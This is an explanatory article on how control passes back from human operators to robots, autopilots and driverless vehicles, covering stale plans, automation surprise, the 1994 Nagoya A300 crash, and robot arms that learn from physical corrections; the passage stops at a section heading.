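# Surprises when control passes back from a human operator to robot autonomy

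## How control returns to a robot and what can go wrong

Robots and driverless vehicles do much of their work without a person at the controls, but they still meet situations their software cannot resolve. For example, a robot arm may drop a box where its camera cannot see it, or a driverless taxi may stop behind a lorry unloading in its lane. In many of these systems, a person called the operator can then step in, on site or over a network, to drive the machine, correct its motion or answer a question about what is in front of it. The change from software to operator is called a takeover. Handback is the moment when the robot's software resumes acting after a person has controlled, corrected or advised the robot.

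*Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, a 1997 paper by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center, describes a robot that does routine steps alone and gives a person complete control for the hard ones, an arrangement engineers call traded control. The researchers saw a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the software cannot predict what state the task or the surroundings will be in when the person finishes. The person may forget a step that the software depends on, such as securing a fastener. More commonly, they thought, the person does the job but leaves a side effect, such as a tool lying at a slightly different angle. In either case, the software's model of the world is no longer accurate, and resuming autonomous operation can be dangerous.

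Robotics has no settled word for the moment when control returns to the robot. *Body and Soul* (2026) uses "hand-back" for a system in which a second AI model, not a person, takes over a robot from the first model and later returns control to it. Much of the engineering is the same (the second model has to leave the target visible and within reach, and issue the instruction again), but there is no human operator for the robot's next movement to surprise.

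### Full control, advice and correction

Handbacks differ in how much the software stopped doing while the person was involved.

The simplest handback returns full control to the robot after teleoperation, in which the operator commands every motion. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a two-armed robot whose arms copy a pair of "leader" arms that the operator moves. At the handback, the robot's arms stop copying the leader arms and follow the software's commands again.

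An operator who gives advice sends the robot a fact, a goal or a permission rather than moving it, and the software works out the motion. In this case, the handback occurs when the waiting robot starts to act on what it received.

A physical or joystick correction falls between the two. The software is already moving the arm when a person pushes it aside or nudges the stick, and for a while both shape the motion, which roboticists call shared control. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, classified 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 in which people and robots divide control. In 30 of them the person guided the robot by hand and in 54 through a joystick or similar device, while only 12 used traded control. After a push, often no button marks the handback. The software carries on when the pressure ends, and it has to treat the push as a disturbance to undo, a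 detour round an obstacle, or a sign of how the person wants the job done.

For road vehicles, the engineering standard SAE J3016 distinguishes remote control from remote advice. It defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (driverless anywhere), and its 2021 revision added the terms remote driving and remote assistance. Both definitions rely on the dynamic driving task, which is steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres, and detecting and responding to whatever is on the road. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes the standard's definition of remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all" of that task by a distant person. In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information when the automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle, meets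 a situation it cannot manage. The system continues to perform the whole driving task, and the help has no real-time deadline.

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, used one example to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. A double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car, and the only way past crosses a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. It is remote driving if someone in the operations centre steers the car round using a joystick and the car's cameras, and remote assistance if that person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself. Wendling put the first car at Level 3 and the second at Level 4, whereas Bogdoll and colleagues read the standard as confining remote driving to Levels 1 and 2, with a special case at 3. For the handback, the level matters less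 than whether the person or the software was driving. After remote driving, the software resumes from a position and speed that somebody else chose, whereas after remote assistance it has been driving or standing still all along and only the instruction is new.

Later definitions keep the same division. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, allows remote assistance to include revised goals but not immediate safety-critical intervention. Under BSI's definition, a distant person who only monitors the road, ready to intervene at once, is driving remotely.

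Simple factual questions do not fit the scheme well. Recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, which the vehicle must perform itself under remote assistance, so strictly speaking a remote assistant cannot tell it what an object is. Bogdoll and colleagues found no clear answer to this problem and classified such help with the higher levels of automation, alongside remote assistance. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus after receiving a wrong answer to such a question.

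One stop can also involve both kinds of help. In the start-up Voyage's system, which Bogdoll and colleagues include in their survey, the operator first gave commands such as "Proceed" or suggested a path, then switched to remote driving if those weren't enough.

### What the software keeps during the interruption

For example, a one-armed kitchen robot might have to put a mug in a cupboard. The mug is by the sink and the cupboard door is shut. The software plans to pull the door open, fetch the mug and set it on the lower shelf. The gripper slips off the handle, and the robot stops and calls for help. An operator takes over with a joystick and opens the door. The operator then moves the mug from the sink to the counter below the cupboard, raises the empty gripper clear of the door's edge, and releases the joystick.

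The software may have kept a good deal from before she stepped in, and added a guess about what she was doing.

| What the software may hold | In the mug task | How it can be wrong at the handback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mug on the lower shelf | The operator may have changed the goal, or already reached it |
| Operating mode | A slow, firm pull, for opening doors | The door is open, and the next job is a light grasp |
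| Path | From the door handle to the sink | The gripper is no longer at the start, nor the mug at the end |
| Queued commands | The next half-second of arm movements | They finish a pull on a handle that has moved |
| Map of the scene | Door shut, mug by the sink | Both entries are false |
| Interpretation of the operator | She raised the gripper, so she wants the upper shelf | She was only clearing the door |

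A conventional robot program stores most of these items separately, so an engineer can inspect the path or delete the queue. Many newer robots instead run a learned policy, which is a model that turns camera images and joint readings directly into robot commands. It is usually trained on recordings of people doing the task. Such a policy may contain no map or written plan, and nobody can inspect it to see which step it is on.

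A robot can still have unexecuted commands left over when a person takes over. Many learned policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, instead of one command at a time as older policies did. Tang and Zhi explain that this makes the motion more consistent because the policy does not make a new choice at every instant. However, the later commands in a chunk are based on older observations. If a chunk holds 50 commands and the arm executes 50 a second, the last command is based on a scene almost a second old. If an operator takes over partway through a chunk, they can change a kitchen a lot before the remaining commands run, which is why the robot software in *HELP* (2026) discards stale actions as soon as a person takes over.

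### Three ways to fail

If the kitchen robot's software continues from the step where it stopped, the gripper may return to where the handle used to be and pull at air, or skip ahead and close on the empty spot by the sink. The software is then resuming a stale plan, which is a goal, path or queue of commands it computed before the operator changed the robot's position, task or surroundings. This can happen even when the camera works perfectly, because the software is only executing the earlier plan.

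A robot's plan for a whole task can become outdated, as can its planned movements. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose plans come from a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text. The paper points out that in earlier systems of this type, a person could physically rescue the robot without the plan being updated, so the plan no longer matched the state of the room. In the paper's own system, the operator describes the intervention in ordinary words, for instance that one robot has picked up the towel and placed it on the other, and the model rewrites the remaining steps.

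In a test of this approach, two robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. They got further with help on request than alone. Their results came close to those of full teleoperation on easy items but fell well short on hard ones. The experiment supports combining help with reporting, but it had no condition in which operators helped without reporting, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from refreshing the plan.

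The operator's guidance can also be wrong, or the robot's software can misinterpret it. The kitchen robot's software might ask whether the door is fully open, and the operator, looking at a poor camera angle, might answer yes when it is only half open. Or she might do everything right, but the software takes her raising the gripper as a choice of the upper shelf. These two failures could look much the same on the video, but they need different fixes. Better inference about what operators mean would prevent the shelf error but not the door error, for which the robot needs independent evidence to check the operator's answer.

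The remaining failure is acting on a scene that the operator has changed. The software discards its old path but computes the new one from a false or incomplete model of the scene. If its map still shows the door shut, the shortest route to the mug may run through the space where the door now hangs open. Unlike a stale plan, this path is computed after the handback, so emptying the command queue, which fixes a stale queue, does not prevent the failure.

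A learned policy with no map can make a similar mistake. Tang and Zhi note that views from different stages of a task may look similar but call for different actions, and that an operator's rescue may alter objects or complete part of the job. For example, an empty gripper in front of an open cupboard looks rather like the end of the mug task, so a policy that had learned to shut the door at that point might shut it while the mug is still on the counter.

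The NASA group addressed this by keeping the software's monitoring functions running while the person worked. In their simulated space station, an operator who is loading a light with the left arm commands the right arm by mistake, and it grasps a fire extinguisher. The software is still waiting for a left-arm grasp, so it does not advance. The operator corrects the mistake, but the right arm is now holding an object that isn't in any plan. The software recorded this only because the programmers had added a visual check of the other arms to the grasping routine. When it resumes control, it rechecks only the conditions that the operator's actions are likely to have affected. This keeps the work manageable, but the software can miss an unlikely change. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted operators to be able to enter changes that no sensor would detect. Their results were preliminary, but the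 limitation they found is general, because a check covers only the side effects that someone anticipated.

### Surprise and error

Below, "error" means that the robot does something unsafe or wrong for the task, and "surprise" means that it does something its operator did not expect.

The second idea, "automation surprise", comes from aviation and describes a crew being surprised by something the automatic flight system does or fails to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace the term to work they published with Billings the year before. In simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, they found a common sequence of events. First, what the pilots expect the automation to do comes to differ from what it is set to do, perhaps because of a wrong input or because the system changed mode on its own. The pilots seldom notice the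 difference on their displays before the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time to recover.

Their evidence suggests that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an instruction immediately before, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Returning full control meets the first condition almost by definition, because letting go of a joystick doesn't indicate where the arm should go. Advice meets it only partly, because the operator has just given an instruction, even if the software chooses the motion. The other two conditions depend on training and displays. Displays are still an unsolved problem in robotics, and Hagenow and colleagues' suggestions for future systems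 include telling people when a robot is about to take or return control.

Researchers still disagree about how to explain such surprises. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, called them a continuing safety concern and set out two divergent accounts, one based on the individual's cognition measured against a norm, the other on how people and machines jointly make sense of a situation. After a bad handback, the individual account suggests training the operator, while the joint account suggests changing the information the robot and operator can each get about the other.

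Surprise and error can each occur without the other. When the kitchen operator lets go, the robot might back half a metre away from the cupboard to get a full view of the counter, then fetch the mug and shelve it correctly. She expected it to reach forward, so the retreat surprises her, even though it is what the software should do. Woods and Sarter found that designers answered reports of trouble by insisting that the system had "performed as designed". That could well be true, but the crew was still surprised. An error can occur without surprise if the operator forgets that the mugs go in the right-hand cupboard and tells the robot to use the left. The robot does what she expects and puts the mug in the wrong place.

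A harmless surprise can still lead to harm through the operator's reaction. An operator who mistakes the retreat for a fault may grab the joystick and interrupt it halfway. The software must then take back control a second time, from a position that neither it nor the operator planned.

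## An airliner's autopilot switched on in the wrong mode: Nagoya, 1994

Airline pilots give control to an autopilot and take it back on most flights. The aircraft's recorders log these exchanges, so investigators can follow a bad handback second by second. On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, stalled on its approach to Nagoya and crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died and seven were seriously injured. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the flight from its data and voice recordings. The investigators found no mechanical failure that contributed to the crash, and the weather was good.

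### From the go lever to the stall

The first officer was flying and the captain was supervising. At 20:11:36 local time the first officer switched off both autopilots, with the captain's consent, to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Two and a half minutes later he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits below the knob of the thrust levers. The go lever commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs to try again. He may have mistaken it for the button that disconnects the automatic throttle, or caught it while adjusting the thrust, because the fingers pull both levers in the same direction.

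The engines' thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off and drifted above its descent path. The captain noticed at once, told the first officer he had triggered the go lever, and said "disengage it". The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to get back down. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots switched both autopilots on. Neither pilot mentioned this on the voice recording, and the commission could not determine who had done it. The commission thought the pilots may have meant to select landing mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the descent path.

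However, the autopilots engaged in go-around mode, which was already active in the flight director, the system that computes steering guidance for the pilots' displays. So they began commanding a climb while the first officer was still pushing the nose down.

The two commands went to different parts of the tail. The control wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the rear of the tailplane. The tailplane itself, called the trimmable horizontal stabiliser, also tilts, normally so that the pilot doesn't have to hold steady pressure on the wheel. It has about three times the area of the elevators, so moving it one degree has much more effect than moving them one degree. The first officer was overpowering the autopilots at the elevators, but the autopilots could still move the stabiliser, and over about 18 seconds they tilted it almost to its nose-up limit.

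| Local time | Altitude (feet) | Stabiliser angle (more negative is more nose-up) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 | −5.3° | The first officer triggers the go lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 | −5.3° | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| By 20:14:39 | 880 | −12.3° | The stabiliser nears its nose-up limit |
| 20:14:49 | 700 | −12.3° | The first officer switches the autopilots off |
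| 20:14:57 | 570 | −12.3° | Automatic stall protection raises the thrust |
| 20:15:03 | 500 | −12.3° | The captain takes the controls |
| 20:15:11 | 600 | −12.3° | The captain adds thrust for a go-around |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 | −7.4° | The stalled aircraft begins to dive |
| 20:15:45 | Ground | | The aircraft crashes |

For a while the elevators and the stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out. The aircraft flew level and then, as the first officer reduced thrust, descended towards the correct path, so his correction seemed to be working. By the time he switched the autopilots off, the aircraft was slowing and its nose was rising. Switching them off left the stabiliser where it was, and he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

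The stall protection then applied maximum thrust, as it does when the angle between the wing and the airflow becomes dangerously steep. This made things worse because the A300's engines hang below the wing, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and pulled the thrust back, apparently still hoping to land. When the nose kept rising, he decided to go around and added thrust again. The aircraft climbed steeply until its nose pointed 52.6° above the horizon, and it stalled. It crashed 100 seconds after the first officer touched the go lever.

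### The command the autopilots kept

The handback failed at 20:14:18, when the crew returned control to autopilots that were still set to climb. The pilots were trying to land and had spent several seconds trying to cancel that setting. In the mug example, this would be like handing control back to a kitchen robot that is in the wrong mode for the next step.

In this case, the first officer entered the command by accident while he was flying by hand, whereas the usual stale plan dates from before the human took over. An autopilot that discarded everything computed before the takeover would therefore still have climbed. To prevent this failure, the system would have had to check the active mode against what the pilots were doing at the moment of engagement, when the first officer was holding the elevators 3.5° nose-down.

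The handover back to the first officer 31 seconds later also went wrong. The autopilot had moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail a long way, and neither pilot appears to have known.

### What the displays showed and what the pilots understood

Throughout this half-minute, a strip on each pilot's main screen, called the flight mode annunciator, showed "GO AROUND". The captain pointed this out to the first officer at 20:14:30 and again at 20:14:45. The crew seem not to have known how to leave the mode, and at 20:14:58 the captain was still asking, "I, that land mode?" Pressing the land-mode button does not cancel a go-around. The pilot first has to select other modes for both the vertical and the sideways guidance, and the commission inferred that the crew had tried only the land button.

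The stabiliser's position was much harder to notice. Two indicators on the pedestal between the pilots showed it, and two wheels with white stripes turned as the stabiliser moved, but a pilot looking ahead cannot see them, and the cockpit was dark. An audible warning, the whooler, sounded when a pilot held down the electric trim switch but not when an autopilot moved the stabiliser.

Airbus originally designed the whooler to sound in both cases. During certification, the British aviation authority asked Airbus to reduce excessive sounding just before touchdown in automatic landings, so Airbus removed the warning whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought a continuous sound would have led the crew to suspect a problem and check the system, and it criticised Airbus for not studying an alternative warning.

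The captain's beliefs about the autopilots are less clear. He may not have known that they were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled the go-around. He may also have thought that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilots, as his experience on Boeing 747s suggested. The A300 could have encouraged that belief, because pilots can press on the wheel to help its autopilot while it captures the approach path.

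The first officer's understanding is equally uncertain. He pressed the electric trim switch three times after the autopilots came on, although it does nothing while they are engaged. He may not have known they were on, or he may have pressed the switch without thinking as he pushed the control wheel.

The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode and was still surprised, so an unnoticed mode change cannot explain his surprise. He could not tell from the mode alone that pushing against the autopilot would drive the stabiliser the other way. The first officer also did not tell him how hard the wheel was resisting until after the autopilots were off.

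### Why pushing the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot

In most of the A300's modes, pushing or pulling the control wheel with more than about 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot. Go-around mode and the final part of a landing were exceptions, so the autopilot stayed connected at Nagoya. In those modes, a hard push released the elevators from the autopilot but left it in control of the stabiliser. When the pilot let go, the autopilot regained control of the elevators.

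Airbus described this override as a protection against a misbehaving autopilot. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a later case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identifies the assumption behind it, that crews would not keep pushing against an engaged autopilot for long. The flight manual warned that the autopilot would continue to trim against the pilot and that "a risk of out of trim is real". But the commission pointed out that the manual presented the override as a safety device while forbidding pilots to use it when the autopilot was working normally. The manual did not tell pilots how to judge whether the autopilot was working normally.

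In a letter of recommendations to the FAA, the US National Transportation Safety Board contrasted the A300 with Boeing and Douglas airliners (NTSB, 1994). The Boeing and Douglas autopilots could disconnect at any altitude and in every mode, for example when the pilot's elevator position differed from the one the autopilot commanded, or when the pilot used the trim switch. The board concluded that the accident would probably not have happened if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot, or if the crew had received an alert that the stabiliser was moving.

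Airbus already had evidence that crews did push for long periods. The FAA case study describes three earlier incidents:

- In March 1985 the crew of an A300 pushed down against an autopilot that was holding a selected altitude, and the stabiliser ran to its nose-up limit.
- In January 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki triggered the go levers by accident and pushed against the climb, much as the Nagoya crew did. He recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.
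- In February 1991 the crew of an A310 near Moscow pushed against a go-around that they had selected deliberately. The aircraft went through repeated steep climbs and stalls, at one point with its nose about 88° up, while the crew believed that the autopilot was still engaged.

After the 1985 incident Airbus added the 15-kilogram disconnect, but it did not work in go-around mode. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this version. On 24 June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin, a notice to airlines, describing a modification that extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the bulletin as "Recommended", a step below "Mandatory".

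China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993 and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. None went for repair in the nine months before the crash. The commission considered that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots when the first officer pushed the control column, and so kept the stabiliser from moving to an abnormal position. It blamed the delay partly on Airbus, which had not clearly explained the reasons for the change or the earlier incidents that had prompted it.

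### What regulators required afterwards

A week after the crash, the Taiwanese authorities ordered China Airlines to install the modification promptly, and the airline finished by 7 September 1994. In August the French authority, which was responsible for the A300's certification, gave operators 24 months to modify the computers and revise the flight manual. The FAA's directive, effective on 2 November, allowed only 10 days for the manual and 60 days for the computers. Airbus reclassified the bulletin as mandatory in December.

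These orders still did less than the US board, the NTSB, had recommended. It wanted the autopilot to disconnect regardless of altitude or mode, whereas the bulletin covered go-around mode only above 400 feet. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs below that height, and that the forces from resisting the autopilot should not grow very large before landing. The board replied that the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit. The Japanese commission noted that even with the modification installed, a crew holding the nose down during a go-around from low altitude could end up in the same condition.

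### The weight on the crew and on the design

Accounts of the Japanese findings differ in emphasis. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the investigation blamed both Airbus and China Airlines, while the FAA says it focused primarily on crew error. The commission's list of 12 causal factors fits the news report better. Seven factors concern what the pilots did or understood, including the accidental go-around, the captain's late takeover and poor coordination. For two of those seven, the commission said the manufacturer also contributed, through the placement of the go lever and an unclear manual. Three more factors describe how the aircraft behaved or failed to warn the pilots, and the last two concern the missing modification. The commission did not rank the factors, so the count is only a rough guide.

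Better training might have helped. China Airlines had used a report on the Moscow incident in its training, but neither pilot received that training because they had not yet been assigned to the A300-600R. The first officer's simulator record has a tick-box entry for misuse of the autopilot in a go-around, though the investigators could not establish how he was taught about this. The captain's record has no such entry.

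The first officer switched the autopilot off at about 700 feet, but by then the crew also needed to know that the stabiliser had moved and how to bring it back. The FAA's case study concludes that a crew who understood the system would have switched the autopilot off and avoided the accident, which is plausible only for the first few seconds. The commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for every such situation under stress, and asked for a design review that took account of how pilots think and act in an emergency.

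### Cruise control's resume button

A car's cruise control can produce a small version of the same mistake. Suppose a driver sets it to 110 km/h on a motorway, then brakes for the exit. Braking suspends the system, but the set speed stays in its memory. If the driver presses "resume" on a road with a 60 km/h limit, a conventional cruise control accelerates towards 110. The driver may be startled, but pressing the brake cancels the command at once, whereas pushing the A300's control wheel in go-around mode did not.

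## Robot arms pushed or jogged off their path

A factory robot arm stores a path, usually as a list of points that its tool must reach in order, and people often have to move the arm off that path. A technician may stop the arm to free a jammed part and then jog it clear, which means moving it with the buttons or joystick of a hand-held control panel. Somebody working beside a lighter arm can push it aside by hand. In both cases, the arm is off its programmed path when the software resumes.

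Industrial controllers usually measure how far the arm is from its path and bring it back under supervision. Compliant arms, which give way when someone pushes them, spring back without waiting for confirmation. In some research systems, the software changes the path instead, on the assumption that the person pushed the arm for a reason.

### Returning to the path under supervision

ABB, KUKA and FANUC, three of the largest makers of industrial robots, each have a procedure for restarting an arm that someone has moved. The details vary with the software version and the plant's settings.

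ABB calls the arm's movement back to its path a regain. When an operator restarts the program, the controller compares the tool's position and orientation with the path on which the arm stopped. The plant's engineers set the largest gap allowed, which ABB calls the path return region, and they can set it separately for manual and automatic operation. If the arm is inside the region, it moves back to the path and continues. If it is outside, the operator must first choose whether to return to the path, go straight to the next programmed point or cancel.

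KUKA's procedure is the block coincidence run, which moves the arm until its position coincides with the point specified by the current line, or "block", of the robot program. The arm moves at reduced speed while the operator holds down the start key. It stops when it reaches the point, and the operator has to press start again to run the program. The arm takes a direct route, so the operator has to make sure that nothing is in the way.

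FANUC's restart position tolerance check compares the arm's current position with where it stopped. If the difference in distance, orientation or joint angle is larger than the plant allows, the program doesn't resume until the operator has moved the arm back or confirmed that it should continue anyway.

These procedures make the arm's first movement fairly easy to predict, because it returns to a place the operator has already seen it occupy or goes to the next point in a known program. But they check only the arm's position, not the workpiece's. Suppose a technician frees a jammed metal plate and leaves it 3 centimetres from where it was. The arm can return to its path with an error of less than a millimetre and still drill the hole in the wrong place. If the technician removed the plate, the arm may drill the table. A plant can add a camera or switch to detect the part, but somebody has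 to think of this separate check and install it. Asking the operator to confirm the restart helps only if they also look at the workpiece, and a prompt about the arm's distance from its path gives them no reason to.

### An arm that springs back

Operators can't confirm every restart when they are working next to an arm and touching it every few minutes. Engineers therefore often use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call it the most common way of handling physical contact between people and robots. In the simple version that they used in their experiments, the controller works out the torque, or turning force, for each joint as follows:

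torque = K × (planned angle − actual angle) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B is the strength of the damping. Suppose K is 40 newton metres per radian and someone pushes a joint a quarter of a radian (about 14°) from its planned angle. The motor pushes back with a torque of 10 newton metres. When the person lets go, the same torque starts to move the joint back, and the damping keeps it from swinging too fast. A lower K makes the arm easier to push aside and slower to return.

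The planned angle in this formula also changes with time, so if someone holds the arm still for three seconds, the gap that the spring has to close keeps growing. On release, the arm moves toward the current planned position, which may be some way from where the person first touched it. This could surprise someone who expects the arm to continue from where it was stopped.

Impedance control is one of several ways a robot arm can react to a push. Losey and colleagues list others from earlier research, in which the arm stops, goes limp, moves in the direction of the force or changes the timing of its path. In all of them, the arm returns to its original plan after the person lets go.

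Returning to the planned path is the right response to an accidental bump, or to someone who moves the arm aside for a moment to reach a tool, but not when the plan itself was the problem. If an arm is carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table and someone pushes it down, the arm rises again on release, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug arrives. After every push, the arm goes back to following a stale plan, in the sense used earlier.

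### Treating the push as information

In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that the arm should use the push to work out what the person wanted and change the rest of its motion to match. Their software chooses a path by giving every candidate a cost:

cost of a path = θ · Φ(path)

Φ lists the path's features, which are measurable properties such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from a laptop, added up over the whole path. θ lists a weight for each feature. The dot means that the software multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. A large positive weight on height gives high paths a larger total, so the planner picks a lower one. The software has the list of features but may have the wrong weights, and it uses a push as evidence of the right ones.

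A push lasts only a moment and touches the path at one point. The software therefore first estimates the whole path that the person would have preferred. It shifts the current point in the direction of the push and spreads the shift smoothly to the neighbouring points, leaving the start and the end fixed. It then measures the features of this corrected path, compares them with those of the original, and updates the weights:

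θ ← θ − α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(original))

If the push lowered the mug, the height feature has gone down, the bracket is negative for that feature, and the weight on height goes up. The number α sets how much one push can change the weights. The software then plans a new path with the new weights, and an impedance controller follows it. (The 2017 paper uses rewards instead of costs, so its rule has a plus sign.)

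The rule follows from a model of how people push. The software assumes that people tend to push the arm towards paths that are cheaper under their own weights, though with some error, and that they prefer not to change the path more than necessary. For any candidate weights θ, the probability of a particular correction is then roughly proportional to

exp(−θ · [Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)] − λ‖corrected − original‖²)

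The last term makes large changes to the path less likely, and λ sets how strongly. This term does not contain the weights θ, so it drops out when the software looks for the values that best explain the push. Bajcsy and colleagues also assume that the true weights are probably close to the starting estimate, and α sets how close. Maximising the combined probability gives the update rule.

Ideally the software would track every set of weights the person might have in mind and how likely each one is. This takes far too long for an arm that has to respond while someone is still holding it, so Bajcsy and colleagues keep only the single best estimate. Losey and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fuller calculation in a simulation simple enough to run both. They measured regret, which is how much worse the arm's motion was than the ideal. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed,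 regret was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 with the fuller calculation.

A simpler method would keep the bent path and not change the weights. In another of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a person wanted the arm to keep coffee away from a laptop. Bending the path changed only the part near each push, so the person had to keep correcting it. With the learning rule, the arm avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections, because the new weight affected every later point on the path.

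The learning arm still resists a push because Losey and colleagues' software replans the path from the original starting point after each update. Replanning from the arm's current position would save computing time, but the planned and actual positions would then always match. The person would feel no force from the spring, so they would not be able to tell by touch whether the plan had changed enough or the arm needed another push.

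### What people made of the learning arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed Kinova arm with 10 people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. Each person used the learning arm and an arm with impedance control alone, and the researchers varied which came first. Each of the three tasks took the arm 15 seconds and began with the wrong weights. The arm let a cup tilt in the first task, carried the cup too high in the second, and passed over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Everybody tried each task twice with each arm.

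Participants pushed the learning arm with less total force and for less time, and its motion was closer to the desired path. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001, meaning that differences this large would be very unlikely by chance alone). Participants also rated both arms on a seven-point scale:

| Average rating, where higher is better | Impedance control alone | Learning from pushes |
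|---|---|---|
| Understood what the participant wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the participant | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate after a correction | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last row, on predictability, matters most for surprises at a handback. The researchers had expected people to find the learning arm more predictable, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.82). Neither was the difference on a separate question about whether the arm's response was surprising. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode". Participants did slightly better on their second attempt with the impedance arm but not with the learning arm, which the researchers thought might mean that the impedance arm is easier to get used to.

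Someone who has seen an impedance arm rise after a push knows that it will rise again, but the learning arm does something new after each push, and the person can't see the weights that determine its response. A preview of the planned motion might help, but participants had only the arm's movement and the force they felt to go on. With 10 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in either direction.

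The results for force and time are less surprising than they look, because the impedance arm had a wrong plan and no means of changing it, so it could not finish any of the tasks correctly by itself. The experiment also included no accidental bumps. Every participant knew that the arm was wrong and pushed it on purpose, as the learning method assumes. In a busy workshop, someone might knock the arm with an elbow, and the same software would treat the knock as a deliberate correction.

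### Learning a preference nobody meant

Even a deliberate push can teach the arm the wrong thing. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug past a woman at a table, and its software knows two features besides the length of the path: the mug's height above the table and its distance from her. Both run from 0 to 1. The weights on both start at zero, so the arm takes the shortest route. She thinks the mug is too high and pulls it down. She is sitting to one side, so she also pulls it a little towards herself without meaning to. With α set to 1, the software makes the following calculation:

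| | Height above the table | Distance from the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Original path | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Corrected path | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| New weight | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The weight on height matches what she wanted. The weight of +0.2 on distance makes the software penalize distance from her, so the planner now looks for paths that bring the mug closer to her. When she lets go, the arm keeps the mug low and moves it towards her. The software has followed its rule correctly, but she has no idea why the arm is approaching.

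She can push it away again, but that push will be imprecise too. If the push increases the distance by 0.2 and lifts the mug by 0.1, the weight on distance goes back to zero and the weight on height falls from 0.3 to 0.2. She would then have lost a third of her original correction and might have to push down again.

Losey and colleagues simulated a person correcting a robot arm that held a cup. The person wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body. The arm at first learned that the cup's closeness to the person mattered, and the person then had to undo that learning.

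### Learning one feature at a time

*Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in March 2018, announced a paper by the same researchers with a simple remedy. The software assumes that each push is meant to correct only one feature. It finds the feature that the push changed the most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, height changed by 0.3 and distance by 0.2, so only the weight on height goes up. The person can still correct another feature with the next push.

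In Losey and colleagues' simulation, the virtual person corrected the arm during an average of 5.24 time steps when the software updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. When the virtual person pushed with perfect accuracy, the two methods gave the same result.

The rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. Had the woman lowered the mug by 0.2 and pulled it 0.3 nearer, the software would have learned to bring the mug closer and ignored the height. Updating both weights would have kept part of what she meant. The choice of weight also depends on how the engineers scale the features, since a change of 0.3 in height has to be comparable to a change of 0.3 in distance.

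Losey and colleagues found both the benefit and the drawback in a study of 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task, the arm carried a cup at the correct angle but too high. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. The researchers told participants which learning method the arm was using and how it worked.

When both features were wrong, learning one at a time left the arm with significantly more accurate weights than updating everything at once. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the cup's angle better but left the arm's final height significantly further from the target, probably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The software treated those pushes as corrections to the angle and learned nothing about height from them.

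In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the arm had learned. However, they did not push for less time or with less force, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. The gain was mostly in what the software had learned by the end, which would matter more if the arm repeated the task.

### Ignoring pushes that the software cannot explain

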